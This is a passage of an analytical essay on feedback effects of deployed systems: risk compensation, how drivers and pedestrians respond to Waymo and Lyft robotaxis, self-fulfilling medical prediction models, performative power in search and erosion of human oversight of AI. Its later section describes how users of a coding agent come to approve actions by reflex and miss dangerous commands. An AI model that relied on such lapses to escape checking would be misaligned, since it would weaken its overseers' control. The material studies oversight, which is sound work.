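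But if belt laws made drivers more careless, deaths among people outside their cars should rise too, and Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in those deaths. The shortfall probably has other causes. The people who buckle up because of a law may be mostly cautious drivers who seldom crash, while the most reckless ignore it. The 45% may also be too high, because people who survive a crash can tell the police they wore a belt when they didn't.

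The main remaining confounder is that a state may tighten other rules at about the same time as it passes a belt law. Cohen and Einav controlled for several of these, such as speed limits and drink-driving laws, but could not control for every local campaign. Their result is strong evidence against a complete offset, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

### Anti-lock brakes in American crash records

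The Munich taxi trial was too small to show whether anti-lock brakes prevented accidents, but American records cover millions of cars. In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), Charles Kahane and Jennifer Dang of NHTSA analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007. Anti-lock brakes reduced the overall crash rate by 6% for cars and by 8% for pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Vehicles with the brakes were involved in fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and, on wet roads, with other vehicles, but in more fatal run-off-road crashes.

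Anti-lock brakes had no net effect on fatal crashes, which is consistent with a complete offset, but risk compensation doesn't explain the details well. In Peltzman's study, drivers became safer at the expense of pedestrians. With anti-lock brakes, pedestrians were safer, and the extra deaths came from cars leaving the road, possibly because drivers who can still steer while braking hard sometimes panic and steer off it.

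Charles Farmer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared models from the last year without anti-lock brakes with the same models from the first year with them (*New Evidence Concerning Fatal Crashes of Passenger Vehicles Before and After Adding Antilock Braking Systems*, 2001). Up to 1995, the cars with anti-lock brakes had more crashes that killed their own occupants, but this excess disappeared from 1996 to 1998. Drivers may have learned to use the brakes, or the cars may have passed to owners who drove differently.

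### Why a car that always yields invites people to step out

Seat belts and brakes mainly affect the people inside the car, whereas *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), by the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball, considers pedestrians. It treats a street crossing as a game of Chicken between a pedestrian and a car. The payoffs below are invented but have the structure of such a game, with the pedestrian's payoff listed first. Saving a few seconds is worth 1, and a collision is worth −1,000 to each side.

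| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, −1 | −1,000, −1,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

The car does better by yielding if the pedestrian steps out and by driving on if the pedestrian waits. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects of the other.

Let p be the probability that the car yields. The pedestrian's average payoffs are

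step out: p − 1,000(1 − p)
wait: 0.

Stepping out is better only if p, the probability that the driver will stop, is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Few pedestrians can be that sure of a human driver, who might be drunk or reading a message. Even if 99% of drivers would stop, a pedestrian who steps out loses about 9 units on average. But if the pedestrian knows that an automated car always yields, stepping out is the better choice, because it gains 1 unit and waiting gains nothing. Millard-Ball inferred that pedestrians could cross with impunity, and that automated cars might be slow in cities as a result.

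This response function is shaped very differently from the straight line in the robotaxi example. A pedestrian with these payoffs behaves the same whether cars yield 60% or 99% of the time, and switches only above 99.9%. In a real crowd, some people are in more of a hurry than others, which would smooth out the jump. Even so, a company that had tested a car that usually yields could be badly wrong about a car that always does. No car can stop for someone who steps out inside its braking distance, a physical limit that the game leaves out.

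### Cutting in front of a Waymo

A driver who cuts in ahead of another vehicle relies on it to make room, much as a pedestrian does. Researchers have tested the prediction mainly on drivers, because automated vehicles record the traffic around them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes some of its recordings as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched for cut-ins in 25,906 clips of about nine seconds each from highways and main roads. Their program counted a cut-in when a car's movement met eight conditions, such as entering the lane within 25 metres of the vehicle behind. They compared cut-ins ahead of the Waymo with cut-ins ahead of human-driven vehicles within 75 metres of it, so both kinds came from similar traffic.

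| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entering the lane | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| 95% confidence interval | 7.43–7.80 m | 9.14–9.99 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

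The median gap was 2 metres shorter ahead of the Waymo, and combining the two intervals gives a plausible range of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 metres for that difference. But the two sets of gaps overlap heavily. If one cut-in of each kind were picked at random, the gap ahead of the Waymo would be shorter about 57% of the time. Speed doesn't fully explain the difference. When Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cut-ins ahead of traffic moving at 40 to 65 km/h, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

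The paper suggests that some drivers deliberately exploit the Waymo, and cites as support the speed advantage of the car cutting in, which it describes as a higher closing speed. But that car was usually faster than the Waymo behind it, so the gap was growing. At the median speeds, the shorter gap would become as long as the longer one in about 2.3 seconds. A driver who is pulling away needs less room, so the shorter gap isn't necessarily a sign of boldness.

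Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer ahead of the Waymo. A company that had assumed human drivers' rate of such gaps would therefore be safe, though it would be wrong to assume their median gap. The rate may matter more, because a car has the least time to react when the gap is smallest.

The measurements also seem inconsistent. The smallest distance between the vehicles during the manoeuvre has a median of 12.1 metres for the Waymo, which is larger than the gap on entry, although by definition it should never be. A manufacturer needs an explanation for this before relying on the 2-metre figure.

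Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated vehicles plan for an extra buffer of at least 2 metres. They also acknowledge that a Waymo leaves a large gap to the vehicle ahead, and that this may give other drivers room to cut in. If so, a larger buffer could lead to more cut-ins.

### Following a car that drives smoothly

Several groups have studied drivers following an automated vehicle, and their results conflict. They usually measure time headway, the time the follower would take to reach the leading car's current position.

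*Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) compared 274 recordings of drivers following a Waymo with 1,032 of drivers following another human. The headways did not differ significantly, although drivers left less space behind the Waymo in traffic jams. Readings that were dangerous on two measures at once were slightly more common behind the Waymo (0.28%) than behind a human driver (0.19%).

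*Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior* (Lu, Tan and Zhang, 2023) uses 399 cases selected from the same processed recordings, so it is not an independent confirmation. The average headway was 2.23 seconds behind a Waymo and 2.13 seconds behind a human driver, a difference that chance could explain. But drivers braked more gently and varied their speed less behind the Waymo.

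To find out why, Lu and colleagues took 50 recordings of drivers following a Waymo and matched each with a recording of a driver following a human whose speed had varied in almost the same way. In these pairs, the followers' behaviour barely differed. Their speed variation averaged 0.48 behind a Waymo and 0.50 behind a human, compared with 0.44 and 0.54 before matching. The drivers seem to have been responding to how smoothly the Waymo drove, and would probably have followed an equally smooth human driver in the same way.

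Other researchers have found that people drive closer behind automated vehicles than behind human drivers. Wen, Cui and Jian found this in Waymo recordings, according to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024). The difference is much larger in recordings of test cars run by Lyft, the ride-hailing company. *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers* (Zhang, Masoud and Masoud) reports a median headway of 1.38 seconds behind a Lyft test car and 2.48 seconds behind a human driver.

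Most of that difference could come from how the comparison was made. The Lyft cars drove a fixed route in Palo Alto, California, in 2019 and 2020. Many of the recordings of humans following humans date from 2005 and 2006 and come from other places, including freeways. The researchers also tried to keep only the moments when a driver knew the leading car was automated. If a driver's headway changed in a way the leading car's speed didn't explain, they assumed the driver had just recognised the car as automated and discarded the earlier data. Selecting data this way can produce a difference in headway.

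*Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also used Lyft recordings and tested three explanations for the shorter headways that don't involve drivers changing their habits. The two groups may have been recorded in different traffic conditions. The automated leaders may have varied their driving less, or differed from human leaders in other characteristics. All three factors contributed to the shorter headways.

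The average following gap can change even if drivers follow each type of vehicle the same way as before. In the simulator experiment reported in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), drivers kept longer gaps on average when more of the traffic was automated trucks, because they were more often behind a truck and kept further back from trucks anyway.

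### Lane changes and junctions

Recordings of lane changes give little support to the idea that people bully automated cars. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) used an algorithm to sort 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo dataset into groups they labelled "cooperative" and "defective". Cooperative lane changes took longer, crossed the line at a gentler angle and gained the driver less speed than defective ones.

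In the published counts, human drivers were cooperative in 61.4% of lane changes ahead of a Waymo and in 56.9% of those ahead of another human. When a Waymo moved in ahead of a human, the human behind was cooperative 32.5% of the time, compared with 25.5% when another human moved in. If human drivers were exploiting Waymos, both differences would be in the opposite direction.

This doesn't contradict the shorter cut-in gaps, because a driver can change lanes gently and still leave little room. The label for the driver behind is also ambiguous, because it mostly identifies drivers who slowed down, and some of them may have had no choice. The sample includes only completed lane changes, so it omits drivers who refused to let the Waymo in. Chung and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of a method because they doubt the dataset's accuracy. Their finding that cooperation increases over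 time comes from a simulation in which vehicles copy their more successful neighbours, and nobody has observed it on a road.

At junctions with a stop sign on every approach, drivers partly negotiate who goes first. Rahmani and colleagues analysed about 2,600 encounters at such junctions in the Waymo and Lyft recordings. Among other things, they measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the paths meet and the second arriving there. They also calculated the hardest braking that the second vehicle would have needed to avoid a collision. These are the averages for vehicles whose paths crossed:

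| | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Time gap, human after human | 4.08 s | 4.68 s |
| Time gap, automated car after human | 5.33 s | 7.35 s |
| Time gap, human after automated car | 3.83 s | 3.85 s |
| Braking needed, human after human | 0.53 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² |
| Braking needed, automated car after human | 0.39 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |

Lyft's cars were more cautious than Waymo's, waiting more than seven seconds on average after a human driver had passed. Rahmani and colleagues also calculated, at each moment, which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their speed. Cases where the human was due to arrive second but went first were more common with Lyft's cars than with Waymo's. The researchers conclude that drivers took advantage of Lyft's cars more often, probably because the cars were more cautious.

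Both companies' cars had conspicuous sensors, so drivers could recognise either as automated. The comparison therefore comes closer than most to showing how people respond to different degrees of caution, which is the slope the robotaxi company needs. But the order can also reverse because the automated car slows down early, even if the human doesn't speed up. The roads also differed, since Lyft tested only in Palo Alto and Waymo's recordings come from six cities.

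The braking figures are another reason for doubt. Human drivers required about as much braking from Lyft's cars as from each other, and less from Waymo's. Where paths merged instead of crossing, they required slightly less from Lyft's cars than from each other. So if people bullied Lyft's cars, they did so only compared with how they treated Waymo's.

### Causes that the recordings can't separate

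Automated cars differ from human-driven ones in appearance and driving style. The matched pairs suggest that driving style explains most of what following drivers do. But appearance mattered in the Chinese field experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where, according to Lu and colleagues, drivers changed their behaviour only when they could see that the car ahead was automated. The Dutch road test changed only the car's appearance, but recordings of real automated cars always combine the effects of appearance and driving style.

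A company does not need to know why people behave as they do to check whether its safety assumption is true today. If people follow a car more closely because it brakes smoothly, the assumption about following distance is endogenous even if nobody has noticed that the car is automated.

How people's behaviour changes over time depends on what they are responding to. If they are responding to the car's smooth driving, the change should appear at once and stay roughly constant until the company changes the software. The change can grow for years if they are responding to what they know the car will do, because more people meet the cars or hear about them.

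Data from a single period can't show which of these is happening, and the Waymo dataset covers only an early period. Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, note that it has contained the same 103,354 clips since 2021. Later versions added maps and sensor data but no new driving. The cut-in study appeared in 2026 but describes people who met Waymo's cars before 2021, when far fewer of the cars were on the road, so it doesn't capture any habits drivers formed later.

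The same group filmed driverless taxis in and around Phoenix from a helicopter in January 2023. They found behaviour outside the range in the Waymo dataset, which contains too few short headways and too little abrupt braking, perhaps partly because Waymo smooths its recordings before publishing them. The software, the streets and the method of measurement also differed, so the researchers don't attribute the discrepancy to any one cause, and it isn't evidence that drivers had learned. To test whether they had, researchers would have to record the same streets year after year and note which software version the taxis were using.

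### Waymo makes its cars more assertive

Designers also adjust their systems in response to how people behave. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* reported that Waymo's cars had begun to drive much more like impatient humans, accelerating the moment a light turned green and making illegal U-turns. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said that cars that were too passive disrupted traffic, and that Waymo needed the change to expand its service in a city as busy as San Francisco.

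These reasons concern traffic flow and business growth, and they match the disadvantage that Millard-Ball predicted for cautious cars in cities. They do not show that drivers or pedestrians had been exploiting Waymo's cars, since a timid car can hold up traffic even if everyone around it is polite. Whatever the motive, the gaps and headways in the older recordings are people's responses to a driving style that Waymo has since changed.

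More assertive cars could reduce the number of people who step out, but perhaps only to a limited extent. In the game, pedestrians wait because they fear that the car won't stop. A company can programme its cars to take their turn at a junction, but it can't let them drive into someone who is already in the road. Once pedestrians understand this, assertive driving in other situations may not deter them from stepping out.

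Assertive driving may not make a guarantee easier to keep if it also makes each step-out more dangerous. Suppose the invented robotaxi yields in 40% of encounters instead of 60%. Step-outs fall from 29 to 21 per 1,000 encounters, and collisions fall from 2.9 to 2.1 per million if the car is as good as before at avoiding people who step out. But a car that approaches crossings faster may be worse at avoiding them. If the risk of collision per step-out rose by more than 38%, collisions would increase even though fewer people stepped out.

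## Measured effects of prediction models in medicine and online search

Hospitals and websites can use their software to hide a prediction from randomly chosen people and compare those people's outcomes with everyone else's, which isn't possible with traffic recordings. Without this comparison, the records are easy to misread, because a medical risk model can score worse on later data even though it saves patients, or better even though it harms them.

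### A kidney alert that seems to fail because it works

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital's model flags 200 of every 1,000 intensive-care patients as likely to develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. With ordinary care, 100 of the flagged patients develop it, as do 20 of the other 800. The hospital then shows the alerts to its clinicians, who give every flagged patient extra treatment that prevents 80% of the injuries in that group.

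| | Before clinicians see the alerts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries among the 200 flagged patients | 100 | 20 |
| Injuries among the other 800 | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity (share of injured patients who were flagged) | 83% | 50% |
| Specificity (share of uninjured patients who were not flagged) | 89% | 81% |
| Positive predictive value (share of flagged patients who were injured) | 50% | 10% |

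The model still flags the same patients, but injuries have fallen from 120 to 40 because clinicians act on its alerts. An auditor who compared the alerts with the outcomes would count the 80 warnings that prevented injuries as false alarms and conclude that the model had become much worse.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argued in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and the treatment it prompts are at improving outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. If the treatment in the example prevented 95% of injuries, flagged patients would have the same 2.5% injury rate as everybody else, so the alert would look worthless.

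Retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for a degraded model, could be dangerous here. Suppose the new data don't record who received the extra treatment. The retrained model then predicts a 10% risk for patients of the flagged type. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, it stops treating this group, and the number injured in the group returns to 100. After the next retraining, the model predicts a 50% risk for them again, and the hospital resumes the treatment. A hospital that retrained every year would alternate between good and bad years, averaging 80 injuries per 1,000 patients instead of 40. No model is stable here, for the same reason as in the earlier example where the outcome jumped at a prediction of ½.

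Lenert and colleagues warned that refitting may not be the best response, and recommended building the treatments into the model. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues replied the same year in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*. They agreed about the danger but disagreed that adding treatments to the model is sufficient. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, so treated patients often do worse than untreated ones, and a model given treatment as just another input can learn that it raises the risk.

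Sperrin and colleagues want the model to estimate a patient's treatment-naive risk, meaning the risk if nobody intervened. This requires causal inference methods and data on comparable patients who went untreated. In the example, there are no such patients after deployment because clinicians treat everyone the model flags. The more consistently clinicians follow the alerts, the less useful the new records are for estimating that risk.

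### How much accuracy simulated models lose

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of the problem by simulating how clinicians respond to prediction models. It used records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days after admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The researchers assumed that clinicians followed the models' advice a certain share of the time and that the resulting treatment worked a certain share of the time. They altered the patients' outcomes accordingly and varied both shares.

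They tested three scenarios:

- A hospital uses a model that predicts death and then retrains it once. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the retrained model lost 9% to 39% of specificity.
- A hospital already uses a model for kidney injury when it builds its first model for death. The new model lost 8% to 15% of specificity.
- A hospital uses both models at once. Each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

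A loss of specificity means more false alarms. If the first range is in percentage points, and 900 of 1,000 patients survive, the retrained model would raise between 81 and 351 more false alarms. We would expect this if retraining led the model to give some very sick patients low scores, because catching 90% of deaths would then require flagging many healthier patients too.

In the second scenario, the problem arises without anyone retraining a model on its own effects. The developers of the death model might not know that a kidney alert was in use, and their training data would look like ordinary hospital records. An assumption about how patients usually fare can therefore depend on somebody else's deployed system. Vaid and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model, so that later developers can allow for it. They also found no updating method that preserved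 performance in every case.

The ranges are wide because they cover many assumptions about clinicians and treatments. The study acknowledges that hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model's advice or how well it will work, so a particular hospital can't use these figures to predict its own results.

### Models that stay accurate while patients are harmed

Treatment makes the kidney model's predictions less accurate. But clinicians can make a prediction come true if they withhold treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when this leads to harm that an accuracy check will miss.

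In one example, a hospital wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped giving it to the patients who benefit most.

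As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast tumours. If they all receive radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast tumours survive for six months. If none of them receive it, 60 of the patients with slow tumours still survive that long, but only 20 of those with fast tumours do.

Researchers often measure a model's accuracy by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In this case, the AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Under the new policy, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 and 20 more patients die. The model separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has widened the gap between the two groups.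 A manufacturer that guaranteed an AUC of at least 0.7 would have missed its target before the hospital acted on the predictions and met it afterwards.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups and the mix of patients stays the same. Before deployment, clinicians treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability is above a threshold. If the treatment harms neither group, reserving it for patients with a good prognosis cannot lower the AUC, whether or not the model was initially accurate.

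Whether a change in AUC means harm or benefit depends on what clinicians did before:

| Treated before | Treated with the model | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Only patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

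Only one group's treatment changes in each row, so a rise in AUC means that group's outcomes have moved further from the other group's. The kidney alert (last row) prevented 80 injuries while its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.66. A hospital that withdrew every model whose AUC had fallen would drop the kidney alert and keep the radiotherapy model (first row).

Hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one, and models usually use more than one yes-or-no feature. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to later work. Their evidence that the problem occurs in less extreme conditions comes from simulations without patient data. In the simulations of treatments that helped on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

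Another check is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. After deployment, the radiotherapy model would fail this check, because it gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But the kidney alert would fail too, because it predicted a 50% risk and the actual rate was 10%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then either clinicians treat each group as they did before or the change in treatment has no effect on the outcome. A model that passes both times has therefore been useless for choosing treatments. The stable credit model described earlier was calibrated only on data it had helped to produce.

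According to the same paper, American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI focused mostly on monitoring predictive performance. This assumes that a model's accuracy in use reflects its benefit, which is true in only half the table's cases.

Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prophecy permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't receive it and dies. Retraining then further lowers the predicted survival of similar patients. Once the hospital stops offering them ECMO, its records can never show whether any of them would have survived with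 it. In the kidney example, by contrast, the retrained model wrongly rated patients as safe, and their injuries exposed the mistake.

### Search results and performative power

A search engine can test people's responses with far less risk than a hospital can, because showing someone the second-best website first does little harm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review performative power, a quantity for such tests that measures how much a company could change people's behaviour by changing its system.

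Take a group of people U and a set F of changes that the company could make. Let z(u) be what person u does under the present system, and z_f(u) what the same person would do after change f. Performative power is

P = max over f in F of { average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] },

where dist measures how different two behaviours are and E is the expected value. For a search engine, F could be the possible ways of arranging a page of results, and z could be 1 if the person clicks on a certain website and 0 otherwise. P is then high if the company can move many visitors towards or away from that website just by rearranging results. The survey suggests that competition authorities could use the measure in antitrust investigations.

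Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used a browser extension to estimate how much a search result's position affects clicks. When a participant searched, the extension could rearrange the results at random, and it recorded which one the participant clicked. Websites near the top usually get more clicks, but they may also be better, so ordinary search records can't separate the effect of position from that of quality. Random rearrangement isolates the effect of position by putting the same website in different places regardless of its quality.

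As an invented example, suppose a website gets 40 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 25 when the extension moves it to second. The average click rate falls by 0.15, so P is at least 0.15. P could be higher, because some people may have switched in the opposite direction and because the company could make bigger changes, such as moving the website to the second page.

An experiment of this kind therefore gives a minimum for performative power, whereas a safety guarantee needs a maximum. A robotaxi company that tried two driving styles and found little difference in how often pedestrians stepped into the road would know only that those two styles had similar effects. To assume a particular rate for every design it might deploy, the company would need a limit on how much any of them could change that rate.

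Search rankings can also be self-fulfilling. If the company treats clicks as evidence of quality and ranks by them, a website that starts in first place gets extra clicks because of its position, and these seem to confirm that it belongs there.

### Separating a model's effect from other changes

Machine-learning researchers call any change in the data over time concept drift. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, divide it into performative drift, which the model's own predictions cause, and intrinsic drift, which has other causes. How a hospital should respond depends on the type of drift, because retraining may correct for a patient population that has grown older but can undo the benefit of a successful alert.

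The most direct way to separate a model's effect from intrinsic drift is to keep withholding its output for some randomly chosen patients. Suppose that 50% of flagged patients developed kidney injury before the kidney alert was deployed, and that a few years later the rate is 10% when clinicians see the alert and 55% when it is hidden. The rise from 50% to 55% is intrinsic drift, perhaps because patients are arriving sicker, and the 45-point difference between the two groups is the effect of the alert.

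This method puts the patients whose alerts stay hidden at risk. At the original rates, hiding the alert for 5% of patients would affect ten flagged patients in every 1,000 and cause about four more injuries. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) raise this ethical objection in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, and it becomes stronger once clinicians treat the alert as part of standard care. A hospital can avoid it by running the model before launch without showing clinicians its predictions, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends for checking accuracy. This silent trial measures how well the model predicts under existing care, but it cannot show how clinicians will respond to the alerts.

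Contamination is also a risk, because a doctor who has learned from the alerts which patients are in danger may treat similar patients even when no alert appears. This would make the alerts seem less effective than they are. To test whether a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns some caregivers to have access to the model and others not to.

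CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses), a deployed early-warning system, has been through such a trial. It reduced deaths by 35.6% and the length of hospital stays by 11.2%, according to preliminary results cited in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. If those results are right, they are evidence from real wards that staff responses to a warning can substantially change outcomes. If developers trained a model to predict death on wards without CONCERN and then used it on wards with CONCERN, there would be about a third fewer deaths than in the training data. The trial measured the benefit to patients rather than the accuracy of such a model, so it can't confirm the losses of accuracy in Vaid's simulations.

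Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require withholding anything. Let A be an alert, D an injury, and CE the effect of the model on the overall injury rate. The positive predictive value the model would have had if nobody had acted on it is

P(D | A) − CE / P(A).

In the kidney example, the extra treatment lowers a flagged patient's risk by 40 percentage points and reaches 20% of all patients, so CE is −8 points. The formula gives 10% + 8%/20% = 50%, the original value.

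CE is hard to estimate because the hospital has to judge how well the treatment works from records in which doctors chose whom to treat, and it can't test whether it has accounted for everything that influenced their choice. The method also assumes that the model affects clinicians only through its alerts. In simulations that satisfied the method's assumptions, the observed positive predictive value was off by about 65% when the share of patients receiving treatment rose by 16 percentage points, while the corrected value stayed close to the true one. A real hospital might not satisfy those assumptions.

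Gower-Winter's method divides cases into bands, for example by income, and gives every case in a band the same prediction regardless of the model's output. It swaps the predictions each time a fixed number of cases has passed. If approving loans attracts more applicants of the same kind, applications from a band should grow while the band is getting approvals and stop growing after the swap. Intrinsic drift should not follow that schedule, unless it happens to move cases from one band to another during a trial period.

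The researchers tested the method on artificial data and on three real datasets with simulated feedback added, because they knew of no real data with confirmed performative drift. On the water-quality and loan data, it detected nearly all but the weakest feedback. It failed on the credit-card fraud data, where only about one case in 580 was positive, which suggests it may also work poorly in safety cases about rare accidents. When there was no feedback, it still reported some in up to 20% of runs, although the statistical test used a 1% threshold. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which a lender might tolerate for a while but an intensive-care unit could not.

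In the same experiments, an ordinary drift detector that monitors for an increase in the model's errors missed performative drift every time, because self-fulfilling feedback didn't increase the errors. Another, which checks for changes in the incoming cases, often detected the drift but couldn't identify its cause.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also found that performative drift was harder to detect once a model had pushed the data into a stable state. A hospital that starts monitoring years after introducing an alert may see steady records and wrongly conclude that its clinicians never responded to it. Withholding the alert from some patients would still reveal a difference. But if clinicians have lost the skill of spotting danger unaided, those patients may fare worse than they would have before the alert existed, and the comparison will overstate the alert's benefit.

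## Usage logs and skill tests of people who work with AI

A clinician who relies on an alert may stop looking for the patients it misses. Any AI system has the same problem if its safety guarantee assumes that somebody will check the output and recognise a serious mistake. An evaluation with people who are new to the system and learned their skills without it can show that this assumption holds at the start. But months of working with the system can change how often people check and how well they do it.

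Let n be the number of outputs in a month, e the share that contain a serious error, c the share that people check, and s the probability that a check reveals an error. The number of errors that get through is

n × e × (1 − c × s).

In this invented example, during the evaluation, 2% of 1,000 outputs contain a serious error, people check 90% of the outputs, and they find 70% of the errors in the outputs they check.

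| | Outputs | Share checked | Errors a check reveals | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the evaluation | 1,000 | 90% | 70% | 7.4 |
| People check less | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 10.2 |
| People lose skill | 1,000 | 90% | 60% | 9.2 |
| Output doubles | 2,000 | 45% | 70% | 27.4 |

When output doubles, people still check 900 outputs a month with the same skill, but those 900 are now less than half of the total. The formula assumes that people can't tell in advance which outputs are risky. If they can, they will let through fewer errors than the formula predicts.

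### Users who let a coding agent run

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis by Anthropic, examines how people supervise Claude Code, the company's agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. At the time of the analysis, the agent asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it act without asking.

Anthropic measured how often users did this and how often they interrupted the agent while it was working. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had completed roughly 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

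Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that reading, since users who had stopped watching would interrupt less. But a user who no longer approves each action can correct the agent only by interrupting it or repairing the result later, so interruptions could rise even if users paid less attention. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. People who distrusted the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session.

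Counting interruptions also doesn't measure how many errors users missed. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction, or staff may have stopped noticing some of its mistakes. Anthropic sells the agent it studied, so it benefits from concluding that the models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. It did acknowledge that part of the trend may come from users adjusting the default settings to their taste.

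Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

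The testers were working in a practice environment, where deleting a file does no harm, so professionals may take more care with their own projects. Unless Anthropic chose the moment of the swap at random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have included more people who click quickly. But even if testers did become less careful, that matters less than how few dangerous commands they stopped at the start. Dangerous commands got through 83% of the time early on and 95% of the time later, an increase of only a seventh. A guarantee that relied on this kind of approval would have been weak from the first request.

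A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission requests switched off by the user. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, partly because people who used the product had got into the habit of approving so many requests by reflex.

### Detection without AI in Polish colonoscopy centres

Researchers can take the AI away to test whether people still have the skill to check its work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced AI that points out possible growths in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, covering 1,443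 patients in all.

Doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction of AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

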